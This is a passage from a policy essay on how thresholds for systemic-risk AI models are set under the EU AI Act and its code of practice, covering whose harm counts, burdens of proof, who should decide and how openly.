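Anyone who sets a threshold has to decide whose harm counts. California's seemingly neutral threshold of $1 billion in property damage gives more weight to places where property is expensive. Destroying 1,000 homes worth $1 million each would reach it, but if the homes were worth $100,000 each, the damage would be only a tenth of that amount, even though the same number of families would lose their homes.

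They also have to decide which mistake is worse. In the earlier example of 200 models, lowering the threshold made sense only if missing a dangerous model was more than 14 times as bad as burdening a harmless one. Engineers can calculate that ratio, but they have no special authority to say whether the public should accept it.

How much proof to require is a similar choice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that denies having high-impact capabilities must present arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. If the evidence made it 60 percent likely that a model was not among the most advanced, a court deciding on the balance of probabilities would side with the provider, but the Commission probably would not. The stricter standard favours caution, but it means some providers of ordinary models will be regulated as if their models were among the most advanced.

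The Commission also does not accept safeguards as grounds for exempting a model. Hacker and colleagues read the Act differently and think a model with near-perfect safeguards might not pose systemic risk at all. The Commission's position is more practical, because safeguards can fail, and if good safeguards took a model out of the category, its provider would no longer have to keep assessing and reducing the risk.

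### Who decides, and how openly

Carey's criticism that the Act lets private companies define the risks they create applies only partly to the code. AI companies took part in the drafting, but the more than a thousand participants also included academics and civil society groups, and the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work. The criticism applies more to the later steps, where each company makes the decisions itself.

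Technical experts can't settle all of this. Hacker and colleagues cite research finding that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can each use legitimate methods to identify systemic risks and still reach incompatible results. Legislators have the best claim to decide whose harm counts, because voters can remove them. Agencies can revise a number faster, standards bodies know more about whether a test is sound, and companies have most of the data.

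One remedy is to state a rule's purpose and interpret the rule in light of it. Carey describes how the EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape and stocks would recover. Scientists later questioned the rule because taking the largest fish left a stock less likely to produce large ones, so a crew could obey the rule exactly and still damage the stock. The stated purpose gave officials a reason to reconsider the mesh size. The code also provides for interpretation by purpose, but where its lists of risks are unclear, it refers back to Article 3(65), whose narrow wording caused much of the problem.

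Lawmakers can also keep a general standard alongside the specific rule, to cover what the rule misses. The code's open-ended search for risks serves this purpose, but each company conducts its own search. The AI Office has some influence over that search because signatories must consider relevant information that it sends or publishes. If it published evidence that many employers were rejecting the same applicants, signatories would at least have to consider the problem.

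Officials and companies could publish the reasons for each threshold. The code already requires companies to justify their risk tiers in the frameworks they give the AI Office, and the Commission must give reasons when it accepts or rejects a provider's arguments. A useful public statement would include the harm, the mistake the threshold is meant to avoid, and the evidence that would change the threshold. If the fairness toolkits had described the four-fifths rule as a rough first check that US agencies used for hiring, fewer people might have applied it to false alarms.

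Public participation is most useful for the value judgements. Few people can say whether a developer should count the operations in a failed training run, but many have a view on how many unnecessary audits to accept to avoid missing one danger, or on whether harm to a small minority should be given extra weight. The Commission took public comments on its guidelines for one month in 2025. The public could comment then on how to count a model's operations, but the Act had already tied systemic risk to the most advanced models, so it was too late to comment on whether discrimination by a less advanced model should qualify.
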